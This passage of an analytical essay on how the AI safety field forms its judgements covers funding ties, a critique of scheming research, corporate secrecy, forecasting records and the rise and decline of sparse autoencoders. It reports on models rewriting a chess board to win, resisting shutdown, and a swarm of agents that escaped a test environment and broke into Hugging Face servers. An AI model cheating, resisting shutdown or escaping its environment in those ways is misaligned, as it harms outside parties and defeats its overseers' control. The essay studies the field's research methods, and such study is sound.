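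Funding is concentrated too. Transformer counted more than $205 million that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder, had put into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, including grants to nonprofits, universities and individuals. Transformer does not say what share of the field's funding this was, but MIRI got about two-thirds of its donations in 2020 from the same funder. Government agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so a group that these donors turn down has few other places to apply.

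METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, shows how closely the organisations are connected. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. It has also hired people from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

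Connections like these could let a few people filter out dissent, but they don't show that anyone does. Funders can support people who disagree with them, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled conflicts of interest in good faith. Some people have complained about influence on research directions. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, for example, claimed that grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders inflated the popularity of one kind of interpretability research. The obvious test would be to compare the proposals these funders accepted with the ones they rejected, but no one has done this.

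Attrition is harder to observe, because people who leave a field seldom explain why and people who stay may do so by keeping quiet. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" among alignment researchers. The writer once voted down a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and now thinks they did so for fear of alienating OpenAI. According to the essay, this silence led to a large mistake. Safety researchers developed methods for training language models on human feedback, which made the models more useful and helped to produce ChatGPT, and hardly anyone asked publicly whether this still counted as alignment research. Christiano, who worked on those methods, has argued that they made little difference to ChatGPT. The essay is one participant's view in hindsight, and its writer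 favours a rival research agenda, but the admission about the vote is credible because it reflects badly on the writer.

### The gap between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Chains of co-authors up to five links long connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

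The separation is probably real, but smaller than 83% suggests. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their own papers, so co-writing a paper makes two authors' labels more alike, and shuffling the labels afterwards doesn't correct for this. Just over half of the authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also warn that 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, but the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide.

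Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and did not look at forums, where many of the researchers in Transformer's report publish. Their results may therefore describe academic conferences better than shared offices in Berkeley.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised the field's judgement more directly. It compared research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

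The most famous of those apes, the chimpanzee Washoe, learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers had raised her like a child and wanted her to succeed. They and others wrote down the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He then began to record every session and count the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funding for the research soon collapsed.

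Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its results. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as cheating, but the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, which may have just been bad ones.

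They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model resists shutdown after receiving conflicting instructions. Researchers could give the model equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, its behaviour in the first experiment would be poor evidence that it wanted to survive.

Other researchers can check these specific faults. Summerfield and colleagues' explanation for them is more speculative. They note that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and that these authors belong to a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, which they say creates a risk of groupthink. But they did not measure the overlap or check whether machine learning papers from outside the community have better controls. Weak experiments are common in young fields, even when the researchers barely know each other.

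Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They praise the field for releasing data and code, which made a detailed critique possible. Outsiders could not have written a similar paper about MIRI's closed programme. In the ape-language case, the decisive critic was an enthusiast who had started to quantify the evidence. A field might therefore correct itself without outsiders if its members test their favourite results strictly enough.

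### Do like-minded groups judge worse?

In an experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale, members of the same fraternity or sorority worked on a problem together. After about five minutes, a newcomer joined them from their own house or a rival one. Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009) reports that groups with a rival solved the problem more often but thought they had worked together less effectively. The groups of friends were therefore also worse at judging their own performance.

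A member who found that he agreed with a rival risked looking disloyal, so he explained his reasons more carefully, and the rest of the group worked harder to resolve the awkwardness. The improvement did not come from new ideas or harder questions from the rivals. If the same thing happens in research, a visitor from another school of thought could improve a discussion without winning any arguments. But the experiment used a short problem with a correct answer, and the effect might fade once people got used to the newcomer. In the long-lived engineering teams that Katz and Allen studied, new members soon talked as little as the veterans.

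Familiarity also has advantages. In *Group composition and decision making*, groups of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Strangers did best when everybody had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when each member held clues that the others lacked. Research usually resembles the case where members hold different clues. Sommers (2006) notes that mixed groups are most likely to do worse when a task is simple or requires people to converge on one answer, and most likely to benefit when it is complex and calls for many ideas. A mixed group should therefore help most with finding possible research directions and less with carrying out the chosen one.

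People who favour diverse teams often cite a 2004 mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who claimed to have shown that "diversity trumps ability". They simulated solvers searching for the highest value among 2,000 positions arranged in a circle. Each solver was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which gives 6,840 possible solvers. A solver with the list 12, 4, 13 looks 12 positions ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4, then 13, and continues until none of the three helps. A team of ten solvers chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best individual solvers.

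The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced the result but rejected the conclusion. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she shows that the accompanying theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. If there are only six different solvers, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six. But the best fifty of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, and in this model fifty copies can do no more than one. The theorem therefore shows only that six different solvers beat one, which doesn't help an employer choose among real applicants.

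Thompson also built teams with the highest possible diversity score, and they did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. However, the score, which she took from Hong and Page, is a poor measure of useful differences. It treats the lists 12, 4, 13 and 4, 12, 13 as different in two places, although solvers with the same three steps always get stuck at the same positions. Both lists are among the ten best in Thompson's run. Together, the ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 step lengths, while her sample random team uses 19. Although the theorem adds nothing to the simulation, the simulation still illustrates how individually strong solvers can share blind spots.

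It assumes, though, that every solver can immediately see whether a new position is better, which alignment researchers usually can't do. When one of them gets stuck and a colleague with a different background proposes another direction, the two may disagree for years about whether it is an improvement.

### The case for shared premises

This difficulty is the basis of a strong argument for insularity. People can't make progress on a question if they have to keep reopening the ones before it. David Krueger says that academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" for most of the field's history. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A researcher who needed their approval in 2010 would have spent years arguing that the subject was worth studying, but in a small group that already accepted this, the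 same person could start work on how to align an AI system. Other fields also hire people who accept their basic premises. For example, nobody expects cancer researchers to hire people who think cancer is harmless.

Shared premises also make it easier to trust colleagues with half-finished ideas and embarrassing results. When few people worked on the problem and AI was changing quickly, a phone call to a friend could be more useful than a formal review months later. Academic review also has serious faults. Some overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT, a practice that one of the main machine learning conferences has condemned. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that the field rely less on trust and reputation and more on published evidence that outsiders can verify, but preparing that evidence also takes time.

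The insular group was also right to take the risks of advanced AI seriously long before most computer scientists did, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. This is evidence of the group's good taste in problems, but much weaker evidence of good taste in approaches, since someone can be right that a disease is dangerous and wrong about how to treat it.

The argument for hiring and funding people who share a worldview was also stronger when most outsiders ignored or ridiculed the problem. University departments now have many able people who accept that the problem matters and have different ideas about how to study it, so researchers in the field lose more by talking mainly to each other than they did 15 years ago.

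### Disagreements inside the field

Shared premises have not produced agreement about everything. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* questioned 17 experts about how AI might develop, what could go wrong and what mistakes the field had made. There was more opposition to standard views than the interviewer had expected:

| Question | Broadly yes | Broadly no |
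|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble today's language models? | 7 | 4 |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI system a plausible route to catastrophe? | 7 | 2 |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 | 1 |

Eight of the 17 interviewees thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members were too willing to adopt the opinions of a few leading figures. Not everyone discussed every question, so these figures count only the people who raised each view. The interviewer had asked about mistakes, which invites complaints, but insiders evidently recognise the problem that outsiders describe.

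Baig and colleagues found that researchers in the field also disagree about concrete projects. The disagreements that remain therefore include some important ones, about what kind of AI to prepare for and which experiments to run.

All 17 experts accepted, to some degree, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The interviewer chose them partly for their diversity of opinion, but someone who rejected that premise would probably not have been considered an AI safety expert. Nobody from MIRI took part, because the staff the interviewer approached were unavailable, so the sample also lacked some of the field's most pessimistic members.

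The field may also select people by the research methods they use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed and interviewed safety and ethics researchers, who generally agreed that studies of human participants are valuable and underused in the field. But those with technical backgrounds rated such studies as less useful and collaborated less across disciplines. Perhaps they know which methods suit their own problems, or perhaps they have had few colleagues who could show them what other methods can do.

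The interviewer asked people for their own views and told them not to defer to others, but did not ask what they thought their colleagues believed. The interviews therefore can't show whether researchers overestimate how much their colleagues agree. Janis considered this overestimation one of the main symptoms of groupthink.

Selection also makes agreement within the field hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists hear the argument that AI could end humanity, 100 find it convincing, and safety organisations hire 50 of those. A newcomer to these organisations would find that everyone there accepts the argument, and might take the agreement of 50 intelligent people as strong evidence for it, even though 900 of the people who heard it were not persuaded. The disagreement of those 900 is also weak evidence if most of them dismissed the argument without thinking about it, as many academics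 seem to have done.

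## Secrecy between teams inside frontier AI companies

Many AI safety researchers now work for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. These companies can give them access to models that outsiders cannot study, but also keep secrets from them. A researcher testing a model may not know how a colleague trained it. Most of the public evidence about who has access to what comes from journalists' unnamed sources and former employees.

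### Access inside four companies

OpenAI is the best-documented case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report on "tenting", a practice that allows only people admitted to a project to see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting while developing its o1 model in 2024. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, tenting separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

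One person told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI staff at first had access to "everything or nothing", but that the company later gave more people access to just the parts they needed. Partial access is more useful than none, but it can also be more misleading, because someone who sees half of a project may be less aware of what they don't know than someone who sees none of it.

OpenAI also divides its work on catastrophic risk by subject. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and given biological and cyber risks to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW concluded that no single team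 now had an overall view of the risks. Jain may have one, as the infohazard coordinator did at Conjecture, but few colleagues could then check it.

A good argument for the new arrangement is that specialists who sit with the engineers may be harder to ignore than a central team, whose warnings can pile up without anyone acting on them. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that its cyber abilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, but dividing the work evidently didn't prevent the slowdown.

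Much less is public about Anthropic. Sherwood News reported that the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new Claude models. Some Anthropic employees were foreign nationals, and the company turned off access for everyone. This shows that a researcher's access can depend on her nationality as well as her project, but not what the company's own rules are.

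At Google, a shortage of computing power limits researchers even where secrecy does not. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) describes staff waiting in line for computing power that outside customers also want. Researchers with permission to study a model can do little without the chips to run experiments on it. Transformer found that some employees of AI companies reported having little more access to the best models than academics have.

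Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started with two partners in 2024, is the most secretive of the four towards outsiders. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by lennxa in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*, reported that the company had about 20 employees, discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and made job candidates leave their phones in a signal-blocking container. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted that the company had published no research in two years. Investors valued it at $32 billion when, according to CTech, it had no product or public roadmap, so they were betting mainly on Sutskever's reputation. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first model might be close.

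None of this shows whether Safe Superintelligence's researchers keep secrets from each other. In a group of twenty, everyone could easily know about every project. In that case the company would have fewer outside critics than OpenAI, but its internal critics might be better informed.

### Theft and publication

Companies restrict information mainly to prevent theft and to control what is published. Protecting against theft limits what employees can learn from each other, which can leave researchers without facts they need. When a company restricts what researchers can tell the world, they may lack critics. A researcher could face only one of these restrictions, such as having full access to a model but no permission to write about it, or being free to publish her findings but seeing only a small part of the project.

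OpenAI's tenting belongs mainly to the first kind. SiliconANGLE reports that the company sped up its security measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT, in January 2025. Tenting could not have prevented that training, because any customer can collect a model's answers without seeing its code. But it could hinder a spy on the staff. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans and disconnected parts of its systems from outside networks.

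The best-known controls of the second kind are at Google DeepMind. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, according to TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 transformer papers, the basis of most current language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

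An embargo delays criticism, so after six months a team may already have started its next project on the same assumptions. A ban prevents that criticism entirely. However, these accounts concern papers that could help competitors, and they don't show how often DeepMind delayed safety research.

Publication rules might also affect who stays. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind had been losing staff to rivals while it tightened its rules. According to the article, Zeki, which compiled the figures, thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. But 25% of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, where outsiders cannot see the most advanced work either. A wish to publish was probably not the main reason those people left.

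### How partial access could mislead researchers

The simplest danger is that a safety researcher studies an older model than the one her company is about to release. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A researcher with access only to a nine-month-old model could have tested a monitoring method on a system that failed most of these problems, while her colleagues worked with one that solved nearly all of them. If the method depended on the model making obvious mistakes, her results would have been out of date before she wrote them up, and her research agenda could have been a poor choice even if her experiments were flawless.

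A subtler problem is that a team may not know how training changed. Suppose it finds that a model lies in 20% of test conversations and its successor in 5%. The team might conclude that more capable models become more honest and plan several years of work around that. But if another team had trained the successor on similar conversations, the drop would show only that the model had learned to do well on that kind of test. The first team could not work this out from the results, however carefully it debated them, without knowing about the other team's training.

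These two dangers are inferences from how experiments work, but there is direct testimony for a third, that researchers choose projects they expect to be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right, so the scrutiny gave authors little useful criticism. He said the process affected which projects people were willing to take on, since nobody wants to spend months on work that will never be published. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

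Internal review could distort a company's published research, and more so if researchers avoid projects they expect reviewers to reject. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that researchers complete ten studies with reassuring results and ten with embarrassing ones, and reviewers approve nine of the reassuring studies and four of the embarrassing ones. Then 9 of the 13 published studies, or 69%, are reassuring. If researchers had instead dropped five of the embarrassing projects before starting, and reviewers had approved two of the other five, the reassuring share would be 82%. Reviewers would have rejected only four studies instead of seven, so the process would look more lenient even though the published record was more biased.

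If public relations staff help choose which papers a company publishes, outsiders would get too positive a picture of its research. Some insiders might too, because staff may have to learn about each other's work from published papers when the company stops teams from discussing their projects. New researchers would then develop their research taste from that selective record.

The testimony comes from very few people, and those who leave a company and talk to journalists may have had worse experiences than those who stay. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure and thought there was still room for research without commercial uses. But he said staying insulated was probably harder now.

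### The October 2026 dismissals

In autumn 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what safety researchers may tell outside evaluators. On 2 October Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed three people after an internal investigation, and that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI replied the next day that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

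At least part of the dispute concerned METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In July OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He considered talking to METR his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that Balesni had been working with people at other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its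 short-term interests.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said they resulted from a breach of trust. It did not say publicly what the three had shared. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule to tell an investigator something important. Outsiders would need to see the rule and the messages to judge whether the rule was reasonable and whether anyone broke it.

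The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Staff could be discouraged even if OpenAI's account is correct, because they will respond to what they think happened. If they don't know which message OpenAI considered unacceptable, cautious people may avoid METR altogether, and METR would then hear less from the people who think carefully about what they say. This effect would be hard to measure because people seldom report that they have stopped speaking up.

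Anthropic staff had dissented in public the previous month, which suggests that AI company researchers do not all keep their doubts to themselves. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

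Safety researchers' willingness to say that AI is dangerous is weak evidence that they criticise one another's research. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A researcher needs less courage to agree with them than to tell a manager that the team has spent a year on the wrong problem.

### Whether to stay or leave

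The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) on the same day as the three researchers' letter. He urged the companies' safety-minded staff to quit, arguing that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and called these real reasons to stay.

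Bengio bases his argument partly on his own poor judgement. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, or believing what one needs to believe. But he was a university professor during those years, free to publish and surrounded by people who could argue with him. His experience suggests that leaving a closed company would not by itself protect a researcher from the same mistake.

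He also quotes Coxon, who said that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as possible. This attitude could narrow people's judgement even without secrecy. A researcher who has given up on influencing the company's direction may still choose her experiments well, but she has little reason to ask whether the whole programme is worth doing.

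Bengio has a stake in the matter because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. The letter says that LawZero and similar groups lack "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that many of his former colleagues stay because they feel less conscientious people would replace them, though they also feel that their work may contribute to enormous harm. Benton left to join METR. He thought there would be little political will to restrain the companies while their most advanced work was "invisible to everyone outside", and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

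Moves like Benton's could improve criticism of the companies' research. Outside groups would gain people who know how that research works and which questions to ask, as Shlegeris did when he talked to Kwa's team at MIRI. But a former employee's knowledge of the models goes out of date quickly, and the company loses someone who might have objected to a bad project before it started. If the most worried people leave, agreement among those who remain will mean less, as it did after the departures from Conjecture. Bengio's advice could therefore improve the field's judgement but worsen that of the companies.

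### Insiders' forecasts of AI progress

Insiders seem to have been better than outsiders at judging how fast AI would improve. Todd, who writes about AI and makes his own forecasts, reviewed 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

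| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
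| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They expected something to take about 30 years that took less than two. The people running the field's most secretive laboratories did better, which would not be expected if closed groups generally lost touch with reality.

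Todd's summary of the leaders' record is rougher than the table. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. At the upper end, that is three times as long as they predicted. This is a large error for anyone planning a research project, though much smaller than most outsiders' errors.

The leaders probably succeeded partly because they had seen unreleased models. They also decide how much computing power to buy and when to release a product, so they were partly predicting their own actions. They have a commercial motive for optimism too, and habitual optimists tend to predict well when progress is unusually fast, so eighteen months is too short to distinguish them from well-calibrated forecasters.

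Some people outside the companies also forecast AI progress well. Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that independent forecasters published in 2025. That makes it one of the most accurate predictions he considered. Todd's own forecasts improved after he corrected two mistakes, which he did by the end of 2025 using public information. He had given too little weight to a recent acceleration, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Outsiders were also mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

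### Progress and safety agendas

Knowing how fast AI will improve should help with one part of choosing safety research. A researcher who expects AI agents to work unsupervised for days by next year can look for ways to monitor them now, while one who expects this in 2040 may work on something that will be irrelevant by then. Insiders have an advantage here because they have better access to new models.

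She also has to judge whether a particular way of monitoring the agents will work, which a forecast of their abilities doesn't settle. Benchmark scores arrive within months, so a company leader who misjudges the pace of progress soon finds out. But a safety method may look successful for years because nobody has yet built a system that would defeat it. Insiders' good record of predicting progress may owe as much to quick feedback as to their access. If so, their judgment would be less reliable on questions where feedback is slow.

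The December 2024 survey suggests that people's views on how fast AI will progress are fairly separate from their views on how dangerous it is. The 1,580 respondents, mostly academics, included the people who expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem only in about 2054. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager at Anthropic, also puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. People with very different information about AI progress reached similar views of the risk, but neither figure is evidence about which research would reduce it.

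Working closely with its models did not help OpenAI notice a serious safety failure quickly. Its staff were better placed than anyone to watch the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but according to TNW the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. This is only one incident, and outsiders, who had much less information, missed it for just as long.

Companies with access to the strongest models still disagree about safety research. When Dan Hendrycks complained about the influence of Anthropic's leaders, he was discussing mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the individual computations inside a neural network. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own work in that area in late 2025. Both companies could study their own best models. Unless their circumstances justified different choices, at least one of them misjudged the approach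 despite having evidence that outsiders lacked.

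## Fads in open machine learning research

Mechanistic interpretability, on which Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew different conclusions, is a fairly open field. Companies hold some results back, but researchers publish many of their methods, and anyone can try them. Researchers in an open field can still waste years on a bad idea through herding, which means choosing a research direction because others have chosen it. Herding may leave very few people criticizing the idea, even when hundreds could.

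Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find interpretable concepts inside neural networks, became one of the field's most popular methods within about two years. Then a team that had helped develop them published evidence against them and turned to other work.

### How the method works

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts this list, h, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then uses z to rebuild an approximation of the original list, ĥ. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to minimise:

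‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt list matches the original. The second adds up the entries of z to penalize the autoencoder for using them, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will represent one concept. For example, one latent that Google DeepMind's team found seemed to respond to question marks. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder might find some they had not thought of.

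However, nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers can't check the latents against one. They can easily measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how few latents it needs. The field got most of its quick feedback from these two measurements, although neither shows whether the latents are useful for anything.

### From late 2022 to 2024

Conjecture's brief work on sparse autoencoders in late 2022 attracted several independent researchers to the method. In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, reported that the latents these autoencoders found in language models were easier to interpret than the individual numbers in the activations. Other teams then tried to build larger and better autoencoders. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling the method to bigger models and studying its basic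 science.

Much of the progress that followed was on the easy measurements. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a sparse autoencoder with a better trade-off between sparsity and accurately reconstructing the model's activations. In August 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Researchers could now use the method without paying to train their own autoencoders, which made it attractive even to those with no strong opinion about it.

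### Comparisons with a simpler method

A linear probe is a much older tool and takes much less compute. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could do this better. Seven of the eight team members had also worked on the 2024 paper.

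The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new disguises. They expected probes built on a few latents to do well on these prompts, because such probes would rely on the few concepts that mattered and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

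Instead, the ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes using a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

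Another test suggested that part of the reason was that the autoencoder had discarded information the probes needed. When the team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes across many datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but ordinary probes did better on average in every condition. Adding autoencoders to a toolkit of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement either. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to do better, say they were repeatedly fooled by promising early results that disappeared once they looked hard for a good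 simple alternative. They also describe their results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

The DeepMind team did find one good use for sparse autoencoders, which was spotting a flaw in the training data. The latents revealed that all the questions in the data were harmless, so a probe could have relied on question marks to identify harmless text. The team fixed this before running the comparison, so the linear probes benefited too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

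Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split the activations into exactly the right concepts, might not produce better probes. He thought the result was stronger evidence against the idea that classifiers work better when they use only a few concepts, and perhaps against interpretability in general, than against autoencoders. He also thought the field had chosen its test tasks badly. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that he had changed his mind because of several failures together, including known defects in the latents and the difficulty of finding any convincing use for them.

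Marks accepted that the evidence should matter a lot to people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. He had never expected such a list, and thought a vague understanding of how a model works could be nearly as valuable. People who had apparently agreed on the method had different views of its purpose.

### The method in 2026

Smith and colleagues gave research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other projects, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, though they did not call the method useless.

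Later results have been mixed to poor. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the tests researchers use to compare autoencoders with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, notes that some favourable results came from comparing autoencoders with a probe that used only the last piece of the text. Much of the advantage disappeared when researchers compared them with a probe that could use the whole text. The survey warns that the choice of probe may not explain every disagreement between studies, because they also used different models and data.

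Sparse autoencoders are still popular. *Latent Terms* calls them a common tool, and DeepMind itself later released a successor to Gemma Scope. Researchers keep proposing new versions, including one that analyses chunks of text instead of single word pieces (*Beyond Token Scale*, 2026). *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version with far fewer numbers to learn, and judges it by how well it rebuilds activations and preserves the model's predictions. Smith and colleagues had asked researchers to spend less effort on measurements like these, but had also asked for autoencoders that need less computing power, so this work partly follows their advice.

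### Was the correction quick?

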